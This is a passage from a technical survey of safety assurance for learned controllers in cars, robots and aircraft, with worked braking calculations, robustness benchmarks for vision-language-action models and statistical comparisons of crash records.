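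Zheng and colleagues say this layer is meant to limit the learned controller's authority, not to make it verifiable. This is attractive in practice because engineers could retrain the network every week without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) supports that aim but argues that a widely used way of certifying such monitors violates the conditions for it. Engineers can lose the benefit if they measure how often a monitor misses danger while a particular policy drives, because a retrained policy may take the car into situations where the monitor misses more.

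Simplex can also be too restrictive. The monitor can use only the part of R that engineers have certified, and if that part is small, the fallback will keep interrupting harmless driving. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) enlarges this part for mobile robots by providing several fallback controllers and computing, as the robot moves, the states from which each one can recover. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults and when the main controller was trained by imitation learning.

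### A barrier function for the stopping car

A Simplex monitor does nothing until the last moment and then hands over control completely. A safety filter adjusts the learned controller's action by as little as safety requires. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula h(x) that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. (This h has nothing to do with the sensor function in the control loop.) For a car with maximum braking b, a natural choice is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

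h = d − v²/(2b)

The filter lets h shrink, but only in proportion to its current value:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The designer picks the positive constant α. If the condition always holds, h can approach zero but never falls below it. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) states the general theorem that a sufficiently smooth controller keeps the system inside the safe set if it satisfies the condition throughout that set.

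The condition gives a limit on the car's acceleration u, which is negative when the car brakes:

1. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so dh/dt = −v − vu/b.
2. The condition becomes −v − vu/b ≥ −αh.
3. Solving for u gives u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

At d = 50 m and v = 20 m/s, with b = 6 m/s² and α = 1 per second, h is 50 − 33.3 = 16.7 m. The limit on acceleration is 6 × (16.7/20 − 1) = −1 m/s², so the car must brake at 1 m/s² or more. If the learned policy commands acceleration, the filter replaces that with braking at 1 m/s². If the policy commands braking at 3 m/s², the filter does not change it. With α = 2 the car could still accelerate at this point but would have to brake harder later.

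A safe action exists as long as h isn't negative, because full braking (u = −b) keeps h constant. But this is true only if b matches the deceleration the road allows. On a wet road that allows 4 m/s², h is 50 − 400/8 = 0, so the car must brake fully at once. A filter that still assumes 6 m/s² requires only 1 m/s² of braking at first. The required braking rises as the car gets closer to the obstacle and reaches the road's limit of 4 m/s² after about 1.1 s. If the policy never brakes on its own, the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s (26 km/h).

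The filter must also account for the half-second reaction time. A command given at 50 m takes effect at 40 m, so the filter must use the limit at 40 m, which is braking at 4 m/s² instead of 1 m/s². Another drawback of filters, according to Jäger and colleagues, is that they tend to make a controller chatter, switching rapidly back and forth near the limit.

### A margin for perception error

So far the filter has used the true distance. If the perception network may overstate it by up to E metres, the filter can subtract E from every estimate before calculating h. With E = 5 m and an estimate of 50 m, h drops to 11.7 m and the car has to brake at 2.5 m/s². The next table also gives the highest speed at which an obstacle at an estimated 50 m would require no braking at all:

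| Largest overstatement E | Braking required at 20 m/s | Highest speed without braking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 m | 1.0 m/s² | 19.2 m/s |
| 5 m | 2.5 m/s² | 18.0 m/s |
| 10 m | 4.0 m/s² | 16.7 m/s |
| 30 m | Full | 10.6 m/s |

A margin of a few metres slows the car only slightly, but a margin of 30 m nearly halves its speed, even if the network is usually accurate to within a metre.

Dean and colleagues extend this to errors in any part of the state. If the estimate x̂ is within ε of the truth, their filter requires

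dh/dt + αh − ε(c₁ + c₂ + c₃|u|) ≥ 0,

with everything calculated at x̂. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ limit how quickly the terms of the original condition can change from one state to a nearby one. The last term grows with the size of the action, because a forceful action can do more harm when the state is uncertain. If ε is too large, no action satisfies the condition. Engineers often then let the filter break it at a high penalty, so that it always returns an answer, but the guarantee no longer holds.

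The researchers tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled platform that has to balance. A model trained on 800 camera images estimated the Segway's position and tilt from its camera. The ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the filter with a margin for errors of up to 0.2 kept it inside. This is more a demonstration than a proof, because the largest error in the successful run was 0.201, just over the permitted limit, and the researchers estimated the constants from sample points.

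Their theory also assumes that each sensor reading fits exactly one state, so a perfect network would make no errors. This assumption excludes the box that could be at 40 m or 60 m. A designer could cover such cases with a larger ε, but someone would still have to show that the errors stay within it. Dean and colleagues point out that machine learning theory usually concerns average errors, not the error at every point.

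### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Most obstacles on a road are other vehicles, and they move. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed rules for driving among them in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turn the legal idea of reasonable care into formulas, starting with the rule that a driver should not hit anyone from behind.

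The safe following distance assumes the worst within stated limits. The car in front, travelling at v_f, suddenly brakes at B. The car behind, travelling at v_r, takes a time ρ to respond and may even accelerate at a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder. The two cars don't touch if the gap is at least

d_min = v_rρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is how far the front car travels while it brakes. With both cars at 20 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 m/s², this is

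10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 m.

If the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must respond within ρ and keep braking at b or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car brakes no harder than B and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalized the rules for cars in one lane, including cars driving toward each other, and used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the rules prevent collisions. A car can apply the rules to each neighbouring vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit, which keeps the computation small.

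The rule has to include the response time ρ because, as *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains, no real car can react instantly. A higher B covers harder braking by the car in front but requires a longer gap. If B were infinite, a car would have to treat everything ahead as stationary and keep a gap of 47 m, which would obstruct traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set values like B. The proof doesn't apply if the car in front hits a stationary lorry, because it can then stop faster than any reasonable B allows.

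All the speeds in the formula come from perception. Suppose the car ahead is doing 18 m/s but the network reports 20 m/s. The last term should be 20.25 m instead of 25 m, so the safe distance is 26.75 m and the rear car is following 4.75 m too closely. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car does the worst that the rules allow, they collide at about 7.5 m/s (27 km/h). A stationary vehicle reported as moving at 20 m/s makes the gap 25 m too short. If the network misses a vehicle altogether, a car that uses RSS doesn't calculate a safe distance for it.

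### Guards that need perception

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who have long experience of certifying conventional software, doubt that anyone can currently show a learned component to be free of dangerous faults. They therefore want to trust it as little as possible and surround it with guards. Their central difficulty is that a guard does no good if it checks actions against a faulty picture of the world.

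They distinguish systems whose guards use no machine learning from those whose guards do. A drone that has to stay inside a block of airspace belongs to the favourable group, because a conventional navigation system can measure its position and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. Sometimes designers can change the task to get the same advantage, for example by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own fenced track. A car in ordinary traffic has no such option. Bloomfield and Rushby compare several ways to guard one:

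| Guard | Source of its picture of the road | Can engineers assure the whole system? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check on actions, such as RSS | The car's own learned perception | No |
| Check on actions | One picture built by two different learned systems | Weakly |
| Simple emergency brake | Separate sensing without machine learning | Yes, for the hazards it detects |
| Check on actions plus emergency brake | Both kinds | Yes, through the brake, which has to act less often |

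An emergency brake without machine learning can prevent only some kinds of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current emergency braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. A simple brake may also stop hard for an empty cardboard box. False alarms affect safety as well as comfort. Uber's developers, for example, delayed emergency braking by a second because of them.

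One compromise comes from nuclear power stations, where an ordinary control system runs the plant, a second system intervenes to keep it within safe limits, and a conventionally designed shutdown system acts only if both fail. In a car, a learned safety layer with its own perception could detect the box early and change lanes, so that the crude brake seldom has to act. Engineers need to prove little about this middle layer because the safety case depends on the brake. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against multiplying the layers' failure rates, because there is no feasible way to show that different perception systems fail independently. They also suggest using several simple guards, each for a narrow situation such as dense traffic or an open highway, with a verified detector to select among them.

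This is a sound way to reduce risk, but the brake can't prevent an accident if it can't sense the hazard. The word "assured" in the table applies only to the hazards that a conventional detector covers, and for a car those are probably far fewer than a safety case must address.

Engineers may also use machine learning in the safety checker itself. Fan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, trained a neural network to predict the set of states that nearby vehicles could reach, because exact calculation is too slow to run while driving. Their checker is faster, but because it is a neural network, it can wrongly leave out a dangerous state.

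### A lidar guard that uses lane markings

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, built a conventional guard that groups lidar points into objects by their geometry, without a neural network. It detects only whether something is there and doesn't try to tell a pedestrian from a parked car. This makes it possible to guarantee that the algorithm will detect any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + c, where k and c depend on the sensor and the settings.

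The guarantee leads to a speed limit. Suppose k is 0.01 and c is 0.2 m (invented values). The guard is certain to detect an obstacle half a metre tall only within 30 m. The car can stop in that distance from at most 16.2 m/s (58 km/h), so that is its speed limit wherever such obstacles are possible.

The original guard can only respond with a full stop, and it brakes for objects beside the road as well as in it. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that reduces these stops through two exchanges of information. In one, the guard sends the learned planner the obstacle it missed, and the planner computes a new action. The car brakes unless the new action passes the check, so this exchange can't weaken the guarantee.

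The other exchange is more controversial because safety standards for cars and aircraft normally forbid a safety layer to rely on unverified output. The guard takes lane markings from the learned system and brakes fully only for obstacles in the car's own lane. For obstacles in the next lane, it only releases the throttle. Bansal and colleagues prove that this design preserves the original guarantee against missed obstacles if lane detection is correct and if lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other's output. They argue that a car with faulty lane detection would be dangerous anyway.

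The tests used the CARLA simulator, in clear daylight and without traffic, with ten runs for each case. They imitated a missed obstacle by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the learned system alone crashed in every run, and each guard prevented every crash. With the obstacle in the next lane, there were no crashes, but the car finished its route in only one run of ten with the original guard, compared with seven with the new one. In a separate test with a different simulator and planner, sharing the obstacle's position let the car get past it in 29 of 39 runs.

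Lane information makes the guard much less obstructive, but also less protective when lane detection and obstacle detection both fail. Suppose both have failed and each fault has an even chance of being passed on at every step. The chance of a dangerous command is then 75% without a guard, 50% with the original guard and 62.5% with the new one. How much this matters depends on how often both fail together. The proof requires only that neither output feeds into the other. In the tested system, both came from one learned driving model and the same camera and lidar data, so a single cause, such as spray on the sensors, could corrupt both.

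The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles either stand still or move away from the car. This covers much freeway driving, but not a child who runs out from behind a van. The researchers have not yet tested both exchanges in one car.

### Safety nets for aircraft

The drones and airliners that use collision-avoidance networks have a much easier perception problem, because aircraft broadcast their positions by radio. The safety nets of Christensen and colleagues, which pair a network with stored corrections, take advantage of this. In flight, their monitor only looks up whether the current situation is on the list of known errors, so it never has to assess danger.

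For horizontal manoeuvres, 40 small networks gave the right advice at 99.65% of grid points on average. The networks and their corrections together take up 4.76 MiB. For vertical manoeuvres, nine networks reached 97.77%, and the total is 222.83 MiB, nearly all of it corrections. Both would fit in the memory of a current flight computer. Looking up an answer takes less than 0.1 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the system has one second to do it. A less accurate network would need a longer list of corrections, but the two together would be just as correct.

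The guarantee holds only at the grid points, so in flight the system rounds the actual situation to the nearest one. Bearings in the horizontal table are about 9 degrees apart, so at a range of 10,000 feet, rounding can shift the other aircraft sideways by nearly 800 feet. The test problems are also much smaller than the real ones. The horizontal version fixes both aircraft at a single speed, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full version would have about 10,000 times as many states per network. Still, safety nets come closer to meeting all three premises than any guard for a road vehicle does, because the state arrives by radio and the right action is known in advance.

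### Machines that cannot simply stop

Most of these guards rely on stopping as a last resort, and on a freeway stopping can cause a crash. Suppose a guard falsely detects an obstacle and brakes the car at 6 m/s² from 30 m/s. A driver 30 m behind, traveling at the same speed, takes 1.5 s to react, then brakes equally hard. The second car hits the first about 4 s after the first began braking, while moving 9 m/s faster. Under RSS the driver behind is responsible, because the gap should have been at least 45 m, but this rule does not protect the people in either car when a driver follows too closely.

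Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A car surrounded by others on a multi-lane highway has no action that is safe whatever the others do, and it can avoid such situations only by staying parked. RSS therefore guarantees only that the car will not cause a crash, not that it will never be in one. A safety case for the public has to count the crashes the car causes and those caused by others.

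A gentler fallback is to slow down and pull onto the hard shoulder. But the fallback then has to find the shoulder, check that it is empty and change lanes, even though it may have been triggered by a failure in the car's perception. For highways, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a guard that looks farther ahead and adjusts the speed instead of braking hard. Stopping can cause problems in cities too, and they note that San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing runtime checks mostly concern collisions and local manoeuvres, and proposes also checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its trip and stay out of restricted areas.

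A walking robot would fall over if it froze in the middle of a step. A simple model treats its body as a mass at height z on a weightless leg. To come to rest on its next step from speed v, the robot must put its foot v√(z/g) ahead of the mass, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With z = 0.9 m, this distance is 0.3 m at 1 m/s and 0.9 m at 3 m/s, and the leg may not be able to reach 0.9 m. If the foot lands in the wrong place, the error grows almost threefold every 0.3 s.

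The fallback for such a robot is therefore a second balancing controller, which needs accurate estimates as the first does. Internal sensors can measure tilt and joint angles without a camera, which makes part of the task easier than detecting pedestrians, but they can't find the edge of a stair. The set R also changes with the ground, the load and the phase of the step, so a region that engineers certified on a flat floor may be wrong on a ramp. Choosing among several fallbacks, as Jäger and colleagues do for mobile robots, might help here too. A robot that can't reach the next safe foothold could crouch or, if nobody is beneath it, fall in a controlled way.

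## Robots controlled by one large network

A growing number of robots use one large neural network as both the perception network and the policy. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction, such as "clean up the kitchen", and outputs motor commands. A VLA is harder to certify than the stopping car's software because it contains no number like the car's distance estimate, which engineers could read and limit. This also makes it harder to tell which of the three problems caused a given failure.

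### From an instruction to a motor command

A well-documented example is π0.7, from the US company Physical Intelligence. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a network with about 5 billion parameters that controls several kinds of robot arm. It works in five steps:

1. Up to four cameras supply images from the present and the last few seconds, each resized to 448 × 448 pixels. A vision encoder with 400 million parameters turns them into lists of numbers.
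2. The software converts the instruction and the robot's joint positions into lists of numbers too.
3. A model with 4 billion parameters (including the vision encoder) combines all of this. It started out as a general model for pictures and text.
4. A smaller network with 860 million parameters, the action expert, outputs the next 50 motor commands together, as a "chunk".
5. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of these commands before it switches to a newer chunk.

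The action expert starts from a chunk of random numbers, a, and refines it in five passes:

a ← a + v(a, y, ℓ)/5

Here y is the sensor reading, ℓ is the instruction, and v is the correction the network computes in each pass. Because the starting numbers are random, the same images and instruction can lead to different movements.

Chunks make movement smoother but slow the robot's reactions. Most of the robots that Ai and colleagues tested take 50 commands a second, so 25 commands last half a second. The training prepares the network for computing delays of up to 0.24 s. With the longest delay, the last of the 25 commands depends on images 0.74 s old. A person reaching toward the robot at 2 m/s moves about 1.5 m in that time.

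Other current models are similar in size. OpenVLA, an open research model, has 7 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 14 GB, which is close to or above the memory that some common robot computers can spare, according to *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026). Alibaba built its Qwen-RobotManip on a model with 4 billion parameters (Zawya, *Entering the physical AI era*). The approach is also spreading to cars. XPENG, a Chinese carmaker, has announced one VLA architecture for its vehicles and its humanoid robot (XPENG, 2026).

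### How the three problems change

The instruction adds a second uncertain input. If there are two cups on the table, "put the cup away" fits two goals, just as one camera image can fit two distances. The robot can't learn which cup the speaker meant from more training, but it can ask. People also leave out what seems obvious, such as that the cup should be empty first. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists open-ended instructions as one reason safety methods for driverless cars don't transfer directly to general-purpose robots. Someone can also word an instruction to get a robot to break its safety rules, as the survey by Li and colleagues describes.

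A VLA's model of the world is implicit. The stopping car's designers assumed braking of 6 m/s², and anyone could find that number and correct it for a wet road. A VLA's commands also depend on assumptions, such as how heavy a pan is or how easily a plate slips, but these are spread across billions of weights, so engineers can discover a wrong one only from how the robot behaves.

π0.7 is a partial exception. A separate world model draws pictures of how the scene should look a short time later, and the network uses them as a guide. A person can look at these pictures, but they don't show how hard the gripper will squeeze.

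Controlling a robot with one large network makes safety certification harder mainly because the network is harder to analyze. π0.7 can receive 24 images at once, or 4.8 million pixels. The largest network in Akinwande and colleagues' emergency-braking experiments was already hard to verify, and π0.7 has about 2,900 times as many parameters.

Even with faster verifiers, engineers would still need a requirement to prove. For images, they usually substitute local robustness, which requires that small changes to the input barely affect the output. Instructions have no useful equivalent, because changing one word can reverse the meaning ("turn the stove off", "turn the stove on") while a complete rewording can preserve it. The correct output is also unclear. A lane's width limits how far a steering command may stray, but a robot can load a dishwasher well in many different ways, so there is no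 single right command to compare with.

### Moving the camera, the objects and the words

LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which several VLAs succeed more than 95% of the time. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one aspect of these tasks at a time and tested ten models. Here are the success rates, in per cent, for five of them:

| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts in a new pose | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed | Objects added or moved |
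| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 70.3 |

Moving the camera is so harmful because these models work from flat images with no information about where the camera is, as *AnyCamVLA* (2026) explains. If a camera 1 m from a cup turns by 5 degrees, the cup shifts in the image as if it had moved about 9 cm, which is enough for a gripper to miss it. The error comes mostly from an inaccurate model, since the image usually still shows where the cup is relative to the gripper. A camera on the robot's wrist helps because it moves with the gripper.

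Lighting matters less for most models that have a wrist camera. In *RoboLab* (2026), another simulated test, success stayed at 90–100% even when light intensity changed by a factor of 500. In the real-robot tests of *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), lighting did the least harm and extra objects on the table did the most, although several models in Fei and colleagues' simulations mostly coped with extra objects. The main difficulty in those simulations was a target object in a new place, which suggests that the models had learned where the object usually was.

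The models that Fei and colleagues tested coped with reworded instructions largely because they were ignoring the words. When the researchers removed the instruction altogether, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks. A safe robot would wait or ask, because a blank instruction contains no information about what the person wants. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero, and the models still tended to go for the soup.

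Newer models do much better. The ten models in the 2025 study averaged 28% with a moved camera and 31% with a new starting pose. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), six more recent models averaged 58% and 60% on the same kinds of change, and the best model averaged 85% over all the kinds of change tested. Ai and colleagues also tested whether π0.7 follows instructions that contradict its training data, such as to put the rubbish in the dish bin and the dishes in the rubbish. It followed them much better than the company's earlier models did, so training can reduce inattention to language.

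Average results can hide a drop in performance on individual tasks. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) tested a policy on simulated household tasks and found that changing the lighting had almost no effect on average, although performance got worse on some tasks and better on others. Changing the starting position of the robot's base reduced success from 74% to 48% at the strongest setting.

An 85% success rate is far from the example threshold that He and colleagues give for robots that handle objects, one failure in 10,000 items, but the two figures measure different things. Most failed tasks are harmless, such as leaving a cup on the table, and a robot that hits someone can still finish its task. To certify a robot, engineers need to know how often it does something dangerous, which these benchmarks don't measure.

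Few such events have been well documented so far. Ma and colleagues write that robots have damaged equipment and nearly injured people after misreading instructions like "move quickly", but they cite no specific incidents. Their argument that a command can be right in meaning and still physically unsafe doesn't depend on such cases. For example, "Hand me the knife" is a clear request, but a robot could carry it out by holding out the blade.

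### Detecting failure from inside the network

Engineers can't prove that a VLA will succeed, so many researchers try to detect when it is about to fail. *SAFE* (2025) does this by reading the VLA's internal features, the numbers its layers pass on. A small second network learns from recorded successes and failures to turn these features into a failure score.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no recorded failures and combines two signals. The first is the distance of the last layer's features from their usual values in the training data, adjusted for how much each feature normally varies. The second is the disagreement between overlapping chunks. If a robot executes 25 of 50 planned commands and then computes a new chunk, both chunks contain a plan for the next 25 steps. When these plans differ widely, the network's predictions are probably uncertain. The first signal is still necessary because overlapping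 chunks can agree on a wrong plan.

*FailureSpot* (2026) computes a score at every moment and uses conformal prediction on successful runs to set a threshold that varies during a task. This threshold, like any calibrated on normal examples, limits false alarms but not missed failures.

A robot that has gripped the wrong object needs a different response from one that is about to drop a pan, so it would help to know what type of failure is coming. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested a detector for this on a real robot with five types of failure, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. The detector identified the right type in 54–57% of cases similar to its training data, but in only 13–22% of new ones. In simulation, with seven types, it did slightly better than chance on new cases. A fallback that depends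 on the diagnosis would therefore be unreliable in situations the designers hadn't foreseen.

Other detectors monitor the outcome instead of the network's interior. Sentinel, one of several that *VLA-Scope* (2026) reviews, asks a vision-language model whether the task is making progress and also checks that the actions are consistent. A world model could provide a similar check. Software could compare the pictures π0.7 generates with what the cameras show a few seconds later, although Ai and colleagues use the pictures only to guide the robot. The comparison would have to ignore harmless differences, such as a moved shadow, but detect important ones, such as a cracked glass. It would also come too late to prevent harm within those few seconds.

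### Separate modules or one network?

Zheng and colleagues would use foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which VLAs are built, to help turn sensor data into an explicit description of the scene, rather than to control the robot directly. The description lists which objects are present, where they are, how they are moving and how certain each item is. Planning and control then work from this description. Engineers can write requirements about it, such as a minimum distance from any person, and a Simplex-style monitor can enforce them.

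The best argument for dividing the controller into modules is that engineers can apply existing verification methods to the parts. Researchers have already proved safety properties of small learned controllers, including one for emergency braking, combined with a model of the machine, and of decision structures that contain neural components. If each module has a written contract, engineers can also replace one without repeating the whole safety argument, provided the new module meets the same contract. After a failure, they can check the intermediate description to see whether the error came before or after it.

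Zheng and colleagues concede that the main weakness is reliance on the description. If it leaves out a pedestrian, the car can hit the person even when every later step is logically correct. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that modules engineers have verified separately can fail when combined if their assumptions don't match.

Developers of end-to-end systems object that dividing the work loses information. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the US humanoid robot maker Figure, uses the example of a robot carrying things while walking. Lifting an object changes the robot's balance, and taking a step changes what it can reach. Older robots used separate controllers and had to walk, stop, steady themselves, reach, grasp and walk again. Figure considers these handoffs slow and brittle. Its robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a continuous four-minute run of 61 actions, and closed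 a drawer with its hip when its hands were full.

The demonstration is impressive, but The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that the company didn't give an error rate or say how many attempts it needed. Physical Intelligence has broader evidence. Without extra training for each task, its π0.7 model matched specialist models at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. It also folded a T-shirt with a type of arm for which it had no laundry training data, about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with that arm. This is good evidence that one network can learn many skills, but it doesn't show that a modular robot with as much data would do worse, because the company compared π0.7 with its own models and with people.

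The Uber crash supports both sides. The software discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever her label changed, the kind of loss between modules that Figure warns about. But investigators could find this fault, and engineers could repair it, because the labels and predicted paths were recorded. If a single network had made the same mistake, the record would have contained only images and steering commands.

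The 2026 paper *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* tests a robot in which a planner reads the instruction and passes only a short description of the skill and the object to the part that moves the arm. This design can protect the robot against rewording, since the part that moves the arm never receives the original instruction. It did not protect the robot against camera movement, which reduced success from 88.6% to 9.8%.

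In practice, the two camps' designs are more alike than their arguments suggest. Figure divides its system into three networks: one plans the task, one sets joint targets 200 times a second, and one adjusts the robot's balance 1,000 times a second. Grover and colleagues find that robots in general are increasingly divided this way, because a large model is too slow for fast control. But the parts are divided by how fast they need to run. Figure's planner passes on lists of numbers with no agreed meaning, so engineers can't write a requirement about them. π0.7's planner passes on short texts like "open the fridge door", which a simple program could check against a list of forbidden tasks, although the text doesn't specify how the arm will move.

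Google DeepMind's system falls between the two positions. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model (VLA) that moves the robot while a separate reasoning model plans, tracks progress and can ask a person for help. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the reasoning model stops a humanoid when someone is nearby and lets it resume only when the area is clear. This probably makes the robot safer, but for certification it has the same weakness that Bloomfield and Rushby found in guards for cars, because the reasoning model also relies on learned perception.

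Much of the dispute is about whether a short description of the scene is enough for the task. Distance and speed are nearly enough for emergency braking, so the case for estimating them explicitly is strong. Nobody has a comparably short description of a crumpled shirt. Requiring one would probably rule out laundry robots without making people much safer, because handling a shirt rarely puts anyone in danger.

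For tasks like that, engineers can limit what the network's commands do without explaining how the network works. A short conventional program can cap the arm's speed and force regardless of what the VLA outputs. If the moving part of an arm behaves like a 5 kg mass, it carries 10 J of kinetic energy at 2 m/s and 0.16 J at 0.25 m/s. The cap doesn't make a knife or a pot of boiling water in the gripper safe, so engineers also have to restrict the arm to a short list of permitted objects.

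A humanoid is dangerous even when its arms move slowly, because it can fall over. When a 60 kg robot falls, its centre of mass drops by most of a metre, which releases roughly 500 J. Figure has replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written balance and movement code with a network of 10 million parameters. That network may be easier to certify than the rest of the robot, because its inputs are joint positions and body motion instead of pixels. Engineers can use those quantities to define staying upright, much as they can define what a collision-avoidance network should advise.

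## Statistical evidence from driving and simulation

Crashes are easy to recognise, even though nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Engineers can therefore run a machine, count its failures and estimate how often it will fail, without analysing the network inside it. But the worst failures are rare, so it takes a great many trials to learn anything about them.

### The rule of three

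Suppose a car has passed n independent braking tests without a failure, and let r be the unknown probability that it fails any one test.

1. The chance of passing all n tests is (1 − r)ⁿ.
2. The larger r is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the r at which that chance has fallen to 5%, so (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3.
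4. For small r, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so r ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Driving at the same cardboard box 3,000 times reveals little more than driving at it once, so this bound holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use.

The same rule gives the mileage a fleet would need to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. At that rate, the fleet would have to drive 3/(1.10 × 10⁻⁸), or about 273 million miles, without a death. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, gives 275 million miles, based on the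 2013 rate of 1.09. The target rises as human driving gets safer. At the rate of 0.99 for early 2026 in NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), it is 303 million miles.

If one death occurs instead of none, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.74, and the required distance rises from 273 million miles to 431 million. Kalra and Paddock show that estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 400 years to cover that distance. Ghalan and colleagues cite a similar figure of 6.62 billion km for a road with one fatal accident per 662 million km. Human drivers would average ten fatal accidents over that distance, so a fleet that had four or fewer would probably be safer than human drivers.

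Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that a car is safe enough before its release. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, similarly estimated that at 50,000 paid rides a week, Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to show that its cars were safe enough. The fleet has since grown much larger, and by the end of June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It drove those miles on public roads, mostly in commercial service, so the data help to check the decision to release the cars but came too late to inform it.

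Waymo's cars have also been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car, as Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area. Alvarez (2026) describes a later case in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same counties, on surface streets only. Analysts weight it toward the districts where Waymo cars drive most. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

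| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. A 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. The count could still rise a little, because Waymo leaves a case out of this row until it has the police report.

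The largest improvement is at junctions, with 15 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 404, a 96% reduction. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) had found the same reduction earlier, after 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87–99%. There were 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, against a predicted 93. The improvement was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against a predicted 169, perhaps because a car can do little to stop other drivers from running into it.

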